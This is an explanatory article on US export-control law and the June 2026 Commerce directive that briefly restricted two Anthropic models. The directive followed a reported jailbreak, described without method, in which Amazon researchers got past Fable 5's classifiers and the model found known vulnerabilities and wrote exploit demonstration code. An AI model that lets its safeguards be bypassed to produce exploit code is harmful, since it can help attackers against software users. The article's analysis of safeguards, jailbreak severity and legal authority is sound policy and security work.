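# Export controls on frontier AI models, and whether they can target a model rather than its misuse

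## What is an export control, and what in an AI model could it control?

An export control is a legal rule that forbids sending an item abroad, or giving it to certain people, without a government licence. The United States applies such rules to many items, including chemicals, machine tools, lasers and computer chips. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department extended them to two AI models. Its letter to their developer, Anthropic (the June directive), required a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off worldwide. Commerce withdrew the requirement 18 days later, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and no court ruled on it. This left open whether export law can treat a general-purpose model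 as a controlled item, as it does a laser, or can only restrict particular uses and users.

### Who makes the rules, and what they cover

Congress set the framework for export controls in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The act deals largely with dual-use items, which have both civilian uses and military, terrorist or law-enforcement ones. Its central grant of power, the U.S. Code section *Authority of the President*, requires the President to control exports of items, regardless of who exports them, and certain activities of US persons, such as work on missiles or for foreign intelligence services. The same section provides the means, including regulations, lists of controlled items and lists of foreign persons who threaten national security or foreign policy.

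The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the detailed rules under ECRA. Other departments run related systems. For instance, the State Department controls munitions exports, and the Treasury administers sanctions.

BIS's *Definitions of Terms* defines a licence as the bureau's authorisation for an export or other regulated activity. The exporter applies for one, and BIS can refuse. A licence exception is a standing permission, with conditions, for some shipments that would otherwise need a licence.

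An export must be an "item", which means a commodity, software or technology and nothing else. A commodity is any article, material or supply that is neither software nor technology. Technology, in the definitions that open the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter, includes information "necessary for the development, production, or use of an item". A blueprint counts, and a spoken explanation can too. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* covers every item in the United States and every item of US origin anywhere in the world, with exceptions such as published information. Most items that fall under the EAR can still leave the country without a licence.

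Several kinds of movement count. Suppose an engineer in Ohio has a controlled design for a laser. Emailing it to a firm in Germany is an export, because the definition covers any transmission out of the country "in any manner". If the German firm sends the design on to Brazil, that is a reexport. If the firm instead hands it to another company in Germany, or puts it to a new purpose there, that is an in-country transfer: a change of end use or end user within one foreign country. Now suppose the engineer sends it nowhere, but shows it to an Indian colleague at the next desk who is in Ohio on a work visa. That is a deemed export, the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. BIS treats it as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. ("Release" is a term of art, and much of the argument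 over online use of AI models hangs on it.)

An individual is a foreign person unless they are a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or one of certain protected people, such as refugees. For organisations, Congress and BIS use the same wording, which covers foreign governments, international bodies and any entity that is neither incorporated in the United States nor "organized to do business" there. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* shortened this to entities not incorporated in the country, but a company incorporated abroad and organised to do business in the United States appears to fall outside the full definition.

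### A listed thing or a forbidden purpose

An item can require an export licence because of what it is. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of ten categories, from nuclear materials to propulsion systems, and divides each into groups for equipment, production gear, materials, software and technology. Every entry has a five-character code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). According to BIS's *What is an ECCN?*, an exporter can get the code from the manufacturer, work it out from the technical specifications or ask BIS to decide. The International Trade Administration's *Export Control Classification # (ECCN) and (EAR99)* gives the example of 0A979, the code for police helmets and shields. The 0 marks the category for nuclear and miscellaneous goods, and the A marks equipment.

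An item control applies to an item regardless of who buys it or what they intend to do with it. A riot shield, for example, is classified under code 0A979 whether the buyer is a police force or a film studio. The destination still matters, because an exporter checks the code against a country chart, and the same shield may need a licence for one country but not for another.

An end-use control instead depends on the purpose or recipient of an export. Part 744 of the EAR contains these controls. In its overview of that part, BIS lists nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons work, military-intelligence uses in certain countries, and some supercomputer and chipmaking uses. Part 744 also contains the rules for the Entity List, a public list of organisations that can receive some or all US items only under licence. A garden hose, for example, has no entry on the control list, so it carries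 the catch-all label EAR99, and an exporter can normally ship it freely. But an exporter who knows that the customer wants the hose for a chemical-weapons plant needs a licence.

The two kinds of control often apply to the same item. Advanced AI chips have their own entries on the control list, and since 19 November 2026 they have also been subject to a new end-use control. It requires a licence for advanced computing items in data centres that supply "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The same chip in the same building may or may not need a licence, depending on who rents time on it. BIS (2026) presented this as a rule about remote access to chips and servers, and its announcement does not mention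 AI models.

BIS usually imposes requirements of either kind by publishing a rule. It can also privately send a company an is-informed letter, which requires a licence for specified transactions without prior public notice or comment. BIS (2024) told industry that each letter sets out the items or activities covered, how to apply for a licence and how the bureau will judge applications. A company that ignores a letter faces the same administrative or criminal penalties as for any other breach, and under part 744 even shipments already in transit must stop.

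Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* recounts that Commerce has fairly regularly used such letters to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. The June directive took the same form, but it named two products and restricted every foreign person, which looks like the strictest kind of item control. Oddly, one of the two provisions Commerce cited was an end-use control on military intelligence in a short list of countries. Lawyers dispute whether a letter can impose a restriction that broad.

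### Four things "the model" could mean

Commerce imposed its requirement on the "model". According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The requirement was also vague, because "model" can refer to at least four things, and a control on each would affect different people.

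Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, billions of them in a large system. Anyone with the weights, the model's architecture, and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. Weights are stored in files that someone can send or steal, so they look more like traditional export goods than anything else in the AI business. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called them the cleanest fit for export law. As of August 2026, BIS's definition of "Model Weights" still refers to ECCN 4E091. That classification came from a January 2025 rule that, as Pillsbury notes, Commerce has said it will rescind and does not enforce.

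When people use a model over the internet, however, the weights stay on the developer's servers. A control on weights alone would therefore affect the developer's foreign staff, not ordinary customers. Rozenshtein pointed out that those staff include some of the researchers best placed to fix whatever flaw had worried the government.

Ordinary customers have hosted access, which means they send requests to a model on the provider's servers and receive answers, without getting the weights or seeing the source code. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5, and for them the control on hosted access was the part of the June directive that mattered. Such a control requires the provider to know who each user is, and a user who is shut out loses help with harmless tasks, such as filling in a tax form, as well as help with a cyberattack. One argument for a control this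 broad is that someone who sends a model enough questions can train a rival model on the answers, a technique called distillation, and so obtain part of what a control on weights protects.

A narrower control could target particular outputs. If someone in Russia asked a model to exploit an unknown flaw in a power company's software, for example, the model might write working code to do it. Rozenshtein suggested that an answer like that might itself be "technology" under the EAR, as information necessary to develop or use another controlled item, such as cyberattack software. This kind of control comes closest to targeting misuse, because it would leave nearly all of the model's other outputs unrestricted.

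Controlling a model's outputs poses practical and legal problems. No output exists until somebody asks for it, so the provider would have to catch prohibited outputs as the model generates them. The government would also have to identify the controlled item that the output helps someone make or use. Mayer Brown and the Harvard Law Review essay both noted that Commerce did not do this in June.

An export control could also cover the developer's know-how, which includes how its engineers choose data, design the network and keep a training run going across a vast number of chips. Some of this is in source code and documents, and some is only in people's heads. Know-how can be passed on in a conversation or by a look at a drawing. Export lawyers have handled such transfers for decades, and the deemed-export rule exists to cover them. A control on know-how would affect hiring and everyday work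 at an AI laboratory. Mayer Brown warned that, on a broad reading of the June directive, companies might need licences for foreign employees who develop or maintain AI infrastructure. Such a control slows a foreign competitor who wants to build a similar model, but it doesn't stop a stranger from misusing the finished one.

### Safeguards and jailbreaks

The main difference between hosted access and having the weights is that a hosting provider can put safeguards between the user and the model's full abilities. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, screen questions and answers with filters, and monitor use so that staff can find abuse and close accounts. The provider's filters and monitoring don't cover a copy that someone runs on private machines.

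A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful tasks, while a narrow one works on only a few. The distinction mattered in June because a reported jailbreak of Fable 5 prompted the directive. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that its own teams, outside firms and the US and British governments had found no universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of testing. It added that probably no provider could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. Its stated strategy was to keep jailbreaks narrow or very expensive and to monitor for any that got through, retaining customer data for 30 days to help.

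Anthropic was defending its own product, which matters when judging its account of how serious the June jailbreak was. Its more general point does not depend on that account. If every model has some narrow jailbreak, a rule that treats one as grounds for withdrawal would take every model off the market. A government that wants to act on jailbreaks therefore needs to measure how much harm a given jailbreak makes possible, and how much of that harm people could already do with other tools.

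### May the government do it, and should it?

In June 2026, a legal dispute and a policy dispute became mixed together. The legal dispute is over whether Congress gave Commerce the power to impose this requirement, and whether Commerce used that power properly. It depends on the meaning of words like "item", "export" and "release", and on what legal effect a letter to one company can have. The policy dispute is over whether a government should license advanced AI models at all, which part of them it should license, and on what evidence.

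People can answer the two questions differently, and did. Anthropic obeyed the directive but objected to it, and supported giving the government power to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set by statute. Rozenshtein found the legal authority plausible but the letter "standardless", and wanted Congress to write a proper framework. Someone else might think the ban sensible but unlawful. But Congress partly linked the two questions. In ECRA's statement of policy, it declared that the United States should use export controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy", and only as far as national security or foreign policy makes them necessary. Anyone who uses that passage to argue about whether the June directive was lawful has to argue, at least in part, about whether it was needed.

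## What did the US government order in June 2026, and why?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June 2026, and had switched both off by Friday night. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company three letters that month. The first imposed export controls on 12 June, the second loosened them on 26 June, and the third withdrew them on 30 June. The government and Anthropic agree on most of this sequence, but disagree about how dangerous the flaw behind the first letter was and how Anthropic behaved when officials raised it.

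### One model, two products

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5 is the version for the general public and has much stronger safeguards. The most important include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block what looks like dangerous cybersecurity work. When a classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for organisations that look for software flaws to repair. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through the programme in early June, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

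Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls these requests a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A user who gets past the classifier may therefore get answers only to harmless requests within that margin. Anthropic's defence in June depended on the difference between this kind of bypass and one that gives access to dangerous content.

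Nobody disputes the capabilities of Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5. Anthropic itself says that it finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* recounts that Anthropic had judged a forerunner, Mythos Preview, too good at finding such flaws for general release. Anyone who fully bypassed Fable 5's safeguards would therefore have a capability that Anthropic had said the public should not have.

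### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Soon after the release, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way of prompting Fable 5 that bypassed some of its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reconstructed what happened next from interviews with more than half a dozen people on various sides. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. Jassy added that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, including those from other developers.

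Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already poor. In March the Defense Department had declared the company a supply-chain risk, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Access to Mythos was another source of friction. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecoms firm when the government asked. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. This may help explain why the directive also covered Mythos 5, which few people could use.

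On Friday 12 June, officials demanded that Anthropic fix the bypass or take the models down. Anthropic did neither, and it received the directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it removed both models for everyone, including Americans. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) still had access to Fable 5 at 9:01 pm and ran a script to see when it would end, which it did at 9:59 pm. Anthropic's other models stayed online.

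### What the 12 June letter required

Lutnick addressed the letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Bloomberg published it on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review. Until then, the public knew its terms only from Anthropic and press reports. Bloomberg's account, carried by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, quotes the letter's central sentence, which required Anthropic to get an "individually-validated license" before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person "wherever located".

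Under the letter's terms, Anthropic, not its users, needed a licence to serve anyone who was either at a foreign destination or a foreign person. This included an American using Fable 5 in Paris and a Canadian on a work visa in Ohio. The requirement also covered the company's own foreign engineers.

According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, the order would stay in force until BIS revised or rescinded it by letter, and Anthropic could meanwhile apply for licences through the bureau's online portal. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for any breach.

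Lutnick gave little explanation for the restrictions. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dawn, describes a fear, stated in his letter, that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Bloomberg's reporters, who read the same letter, wrote that he had given no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. The two accounts are compatible, because Lutnick named the kind of risk that the cited rules deal with but offered no facts to show that these models posed it. Harvard Law Review also noted that he never explained which military-intelligence uses he had in mind.

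### How Commerce lifted the controls

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, and on Monday 15 June they met officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, at the Commerce Department. Herrera and Nolan found that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. On 18 June, members of Congress wrote to Lutnick with questions, and on 23 June an Anthropic customer sued.

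On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, this time to Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief compute officer. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes the main terms. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the annex covered more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies. The restrictions on Fable 5 did not change.

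Strangely, this meant that the version with fewer safeguards came back first. Under the letter's wording, a foreign engineer at Anthropic could now use Mythos 5 without a licence but not Fable 5, which is the same model with more safeguards. The exemption makes more sense as a judgement about users, because Commerce knew who the listed organisations were, whereas Fable 5 was open to almost anyone. Lutnick had begun by restricting two named products for every foreign person, but within two weeks he was distinguishing between recipients, as an end-use control does.

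Lutnick withdrew the requirement altogether on 30 June. He wrote on X that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" and that neither Mythos 5 nor Fable 5 now needed a licence (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July.

Some later reports made this sound like a partial retreat. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, wrote that the controls had been "relaxed", and S&P Global (2026) wrote that the agency had "partially reversed" them. Those words fit 26 June and not 30 June, as the terms of the three letters show:

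| User and model | From 12 June | From 26 June | From 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign members of the public, Fable 5 | Licence required | Licence required | No licence |
| Anthropic's foreign staff, Fable 5 | Licence required | Licence required | No licence |
| Anthropic's foreign staff, Mythos 5 | Licence required | No licence | No licence |
| Foreign staff of listed organisations, Mythos 5 | Licence required | No licence | No licence |
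| All other foreign persons, Mythos 5 | Licence required | Licence required | No licence |

The confusion may arise because Mythos 5 stayed restricted in practice. Anthropic had never offered it to the public, and on 30 June the company was still coordinating with the government about expanding access for its Glasswing partners. But Commerce no longer required a licence for them.

Reports also differ on which model's safeguards Amazon's researchers had bypassed. An administration official told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*) that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. The 12 June letter covered both models but gave no details of a bypass, so its inclusion of Mythos 5 is not evidence that anyone had bypassed that model's safeguards. The White House adviser David Sacks and Anthropic disagree on most other points, but both say the bypass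 was of Fable 5's safeguards. The official may have meant the underlying model, since the government feared that users could access Mythos' capabilities through Fable 5.

### Was the bypass serious?

Sacks gave the administration's account on X on 13 June, which Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reports in detail. He said a partner trusted by both sides had found a jailbreak of the guardrails that separate the consumer product from the full cyber abilities of Mythos. The administration asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and when he refused, it "reluctantly" imposed the export control. Sacks pointed out that Anthropic had itself lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, and he argued that a bypass that let people use a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. He denied that the order was connected to Anthropic's earlier disputes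 with the government.

Other officials gave different reasons. The official who spoke to Axios said that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security apparatus, perhaps within a few weeks. Fixing the bypass would satisfy Sacks but would not harden government systems. Lutnick's letter added a third reason, concern about foreign military intelligence. The three reasons are compatible, but each implies a different test for when to lift the controls.

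Anthropic's answer was that the bypass had exposed nothing special. On 12 June it said that it had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a small number of minor, already known flaws. Its fuller account on 30 June added that in one case the model had also written code to demonstrate an exploit. By then the company had tried the same tasks on weaker models:

- Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could all identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5.
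- Every model that Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. These were Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7.

Anthropic concluded that the technique had reached only the safety margin, the routine defensive work that the classifiers block as a precaution. If that is right, the incident does little to support the fear in Lutnick's letter, because a Chinese military-intelligence service could have gotten the same help from a Chinese model.

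The comparison has limits. Anthropic ran it on its own product while trying to get that product back on the market, and the results cover only the software that Amazon's researchers had tried. A weaker model may match Fable 5 on easy flaws and fail on hard ones. The most important question is whether the technique would have worked on a task that only a Mythos-class model can do. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, and the administration has not published a case in which it did.

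The administration responded to the comparison only indirectly. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reported that an official told Axios other models on the market did not pose the same risk because they fell short of Mythos's level. On this view, any bypass of the safeguards is alarming because the model is so capable. Anthropic instead judged the bypass by the outputs it had produced so far. An official who reasons from capability will want to act before anyone has found the worst use of a bypass, but will also have grounds to act on almost every bypass of a strong model.

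Outside experts mostly took Anthropic's side. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter on 14 June asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Security expert Katie Moussouris called the government's response wildly disproportionate and said that defenders, not attackers, use the technique, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*. Her view is useful because she had read Amazon's report, although she reviewed it at Anthropic's request.

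Anthropic also worked with the government to train a new classifier. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the rest may yield information too vague to help an attacker. That figure covers only this technique, not jailbreaks in general. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than before.

According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after this change and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the directive. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that the directive "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that such assessments were CAISI's job. It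 would be awkward for Commerce if its own testers thought the original safeguards were that strong, but only Anthropic has reported their view, and strong safeguards can still have a gap.

### Did Anthropic refuse to cooperate?

Both sides agree that officials asked Anthropic to act before sending the letter, and that Fable 5 stayed online. They disagree about how much time and warning the company had. Senior White House officials told Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to work with them. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model, and that nobody had told it of a national security threat before then.

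Both could be roughly true. flyingpenguin's *Amazon Told the White House to Kill Anthropic Fable Model*, a commentator's blog post, relays Anthropic's statement that the 90-minute demand came in a call at 1:30 pm on 12 June. The letter followed almost four hours later, which left time for several tense calls. Politico reported three with Amodei. The Decoder places the 90 minutes after the letter, which fits the record less well because Willison was still using Fable 5 more than three and a half hours after the letter arrived. Either way, 90 minutes was probably too short to build and test a new classifier, which would have left withdrawal as the only way to comply.

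Accounts of the days before the release also conflict. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its deployment. The official who spoke to Axios said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release of its latest models. If officials approved the launch, they changed their minds within three days, and Amazon's report is the obvious reason.

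Semafor also reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the bypass or gained access to Mythos, but it could not establish what evidence the government had. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the White House never raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak, and that the company blocks its products inside China. It is hard to give the claim much weight, because good evidence of Chinese use would have been the officials' best argument for the order, which gave them a reason to raise it with Anthropic.

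A source told Axios that the government may have escalated less because of the security risk than because of its broader relationship with Anthropic, and that officials resented what they saw as a "lack of seriousness" in how the company handled the release. This doesn't show that the security concern was a pretext, since a company's attitude to a reported flaw is relevant to how far a government can rely on its safeguards. But that attitude is a reason to restrict a particular developer rather than a model, and the government might have only phoned a rival with a similar model and better relations instead of sending it a letter.

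### What Anthropic promised in return

Lutnick's 30 June letter listed three commitments, as Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported. Anthropic would look for security risks and deal with them proactively, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic published a longer list on the same day, saying that it combined existing work with new proposals:

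- For models that push the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give government partners early access to the models and their safeguards, with its own staff on hand during the tests.
- It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, tell the government about them, and share new safeguards for independent testing. Officials will also see its threat reports before publication.
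- It will set up teams and provide computing power for joint research with the government.
- It will work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for all developers of frontier models.

Separately, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion, but Anthropic did not publish a score for it.

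The June directive applied to two named models. In return for lifting it, Commerce obtained these promises, which gave it a role in the release of models that did not yet exist. Lutnick also reserved Commerce's right to reimpose a licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane.

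### What the government did not disclose

Several facts that would help to settle the dispute never became public:

- The government's evaluation of the risk. Kessler said that one existed, but Lutnick put no technical findings in the 12 June letter.
- The evidence, if any, that a group linked to China had used the bypass or reached Mythos.
- What persuaded Commerce to lift the controls. Lutnick referred to "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, without saying how they had changed since 12 June. The new classifier is the main technical change that Anthropic announced, and it addressed one technique in Fable 5.
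- The detailed terms of Anthropic's commitments. Spencer Fane noted that these remain undisclosed and that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing the controls, so outsiders cannot tell what would count as a breach.

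## Is an AI model an item that export law can control?

Under the EAR, a licence requirement must apply to an item, meaning a commodity, software or technology. An AI model running on a company's servers is not a commodity, so Commerce could require a licence for Claude Fable 5 only if the model, or some part of it, was software or technology. The weights fit those definitions fairly well, but the finished model fits them badly, and its answers fit them only when they help someone make or use something the law already covers.

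### Why weights fit best

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines software as one or more programs fixed in a tangible medium, and a program as a sequence of instructions that a computer can carry out. A file of weights is a long list of numbers and contains no instructions. The model's code combines those numbers with what the user has typed to calculate an answer. The code and weights together make a working program, and BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule on exports of chips and model weights, describes AI models as "software programs".

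Weights by themselves look more like technology, the category for information needed to develop, produce or use an item. BIS wrote in the same rule that a model without trained weights "produces meaningless outputs", so the weights are information needed to use the rest of the model, which is software. The Harvard Law Review essay likewise concluded that giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology.

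BIS also had practical reasons for choosing the weights. A model's architecture and supporting code are often public, or a competent rival can work them out, but producing the weights of a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips running for months. Someone who holds the weights can remove safeguards more easily than a customer who only sends prompts. The weights are also a file that anyone who has it can copy, so one leak may be impossible to reverse. BIS saw less need to control the architecture and code, because a foreign military with those but not the weights couldn't run the model.

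### What is the model necessary for?

Commerce's letter of 12 June applied to the models themselves. Mayer Brown pointed out that a model is technology only if it is necessary for developing, producing or using some other item, and that Commerce Secretary Lutnick did not name such an item.

Congress used the word "necessary" in the statute, but Mayer Brown points out that the EAR use "required". BIS defines "required" narrowly, as only the portion of technology "peculiarly responsible" for an item's controlled performance or function. If a company trained a small neural network to keep a laser above the power level at which export controls begin, the network's weights would arguably be peculiarly responsible for that performance, and an existing entry for laser technology might cover them. Fable 5 might help with the laser too, but it would help just as readily with unrelated tasks such as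 preparing a tax return, and no particular item depends on it in the same way.

The government's best answer would be to name hacking software as the item, since Fable 5's underlying model is extremely good at finding and exploiting flaws. But people wrote hacking software for decades without the model, so it is hard to call the model necessary and even harder to call it peculiarly responsible. Commerce could reply that some attacks are impossible without a model of this class. It would then have to identify those attacks, and the June letter contained no technical findings.

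The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models" in a list of forms that information can take. Mayer Brown gives the word little weight because it has been there since at least 1996. It appears alongside blueprints and diagrams, where it more naturally means an engineering model.

Treating the model as software avoids the problem, because software doesn't have to be for anything else. But the deemed-export rule covers only technology and source code. It leaves out object code, the form in which a computer runs a program, as Harvard Law Review notes. A control on Fable 5 as running software would therefore not cover a Canadian engineer working in Ohio, whom Lutnick clearly meant to include. To restrict foreign persons inside the United States, Commerce would have to call the model technology and then say what it is technology for. BIS had not said in its 2025 rule whether models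 are technology, so Commerce had no earlier position to rely on.

### The only listing of model weights

BIS has put weights on the control list once. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued a week before leaving office in January 2025, created ECCN 4E091 (4 for computers, E for technology) to cover the weights of AI models trained with 10^26 or more operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as additions. BIS chose this measure because models trained with more computation tend to perform better, but it called the figure a proxy and promised to consider better measures. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) put the threshold at roughly double the computation used to train the most advanced models of the time, so the entry covered no existing model.

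A note to the entry shows how to count. For each piece of training data, a simple network does one multiplication and one addition per parameter to produce its output, which makes two operations. Working backwards through the network to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For a language model with N parameters and D tokens (the fragments of text it learns from), this gives:

training operations ≈ 6 × N × D

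A model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just enough to bring its weights under the entry. With 16 trillion tokens, the total would be 0.96 × 10^26, and the weights would fall outside the entry. Parameter count alone can be a poor guide to coverage, because BIS counted operations and many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. If the trillion-parameter model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, its total would drop to about 10^25.

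BIS anticipated that a developer might avoid the threshold by using a large model to write training data for a smaller one and exporting the smaller one. Under the rule, if more than 10 per cent of a model's training used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to count the operations spent generating that data toward the model's total. If the other model's weights were unpublished, the developer also had to count the operations spent training it. For example, if a small model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train and the unpublished model that generated its data took 6 × 10^25, the small model's total would be at least 1.1 × 10^26, although neither model would have reached the threshold alone.

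The entry did not apply to:

- Published weights. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, therefore needed no licence.
- Models built on published weights, unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of the training needed to match the best open-weight model, whichever was higher.
- Closed weights, if training them took fewer operations than it would take to match the best open-weight model.

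The last exemption meant that the effective threshold could rise. If matching the best open model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a US developer could export closed weights trained with 2 × 10^26. BIS reasoned that nobody would divert weaker weights when they could download stronger ones. The publisher's nationality made no difference, so a Chinese laboratory could have made an American company's weights exempt by releasing a better open model. Anthropic used similar reasoning in June, when it argued that a Chinese model could find the same flaws as Fable 5, but Lutnick's letter contained no such test.

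BIS required a licence to export weights above the threshold to any destination, and would presumptively refuse it for most destinations. It made an exception for companies with headquarters in the United States or 18 partner countries, provided they stored the weights securely and kept them out of Macau and arms-embargoed countries. The entry also applied to weights that foreign developers trained abroad on chips subject to the EAR. The security conditions appear in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the rule in a database of AI policy documents. One condition, aimed at slow theft, required the operator to restrict a connection to a narrow, well-defined interface if someone could extract the weights through it within six months.

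Though strict, 4E091 would have affected far fewer people than the June directive. The Bureau of Industry and Security placed no new restrictions on using models through apps or application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other software send requests to a model. It also exempted employees of companies based in the United States or partner countries from the deemed-export requirement. Anthropic's foreign engineers could therefore have kept working with its weights, and a customer in Paris could have kept using the model.

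### From non-enforcement to removal

Exporters were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025. On 13 May, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule, so in practice nobody needed a licence under 4E091.

Despite that announcement, the rule was still legally in effect in May 2026, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Commerce told GAO that it had only begun rescinding the framework, which would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until it finished. GAO also found that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress. Accounts written after the announcement often say the rule had already ended, contrary to GAO's conclusion. Rozenshtein wrote that President Trump rescinded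 it immediately on retaking office, and Harvard Law Review dates the rescission to May 2025.

Entry 4E091 was still on the control list when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Harvard Law Review wrote that it had been removed, and that Commerce was therefore unlikely to have been able to use the list in the June dispute. But the entry would have done little for Lutnick, because enforcing it could have stopped Anthropic from sending weights abroad but not from answering foreign customers.

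BIS was slow to rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. After saying that it intended to rescind "portions" of the framework, it sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). Morrison Foerster reported that BIS had removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including 4E091. The removal took place on 19 November 2026, through an interim final rule mainly about remote access to computing power. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) also described this as formalising the rescission.

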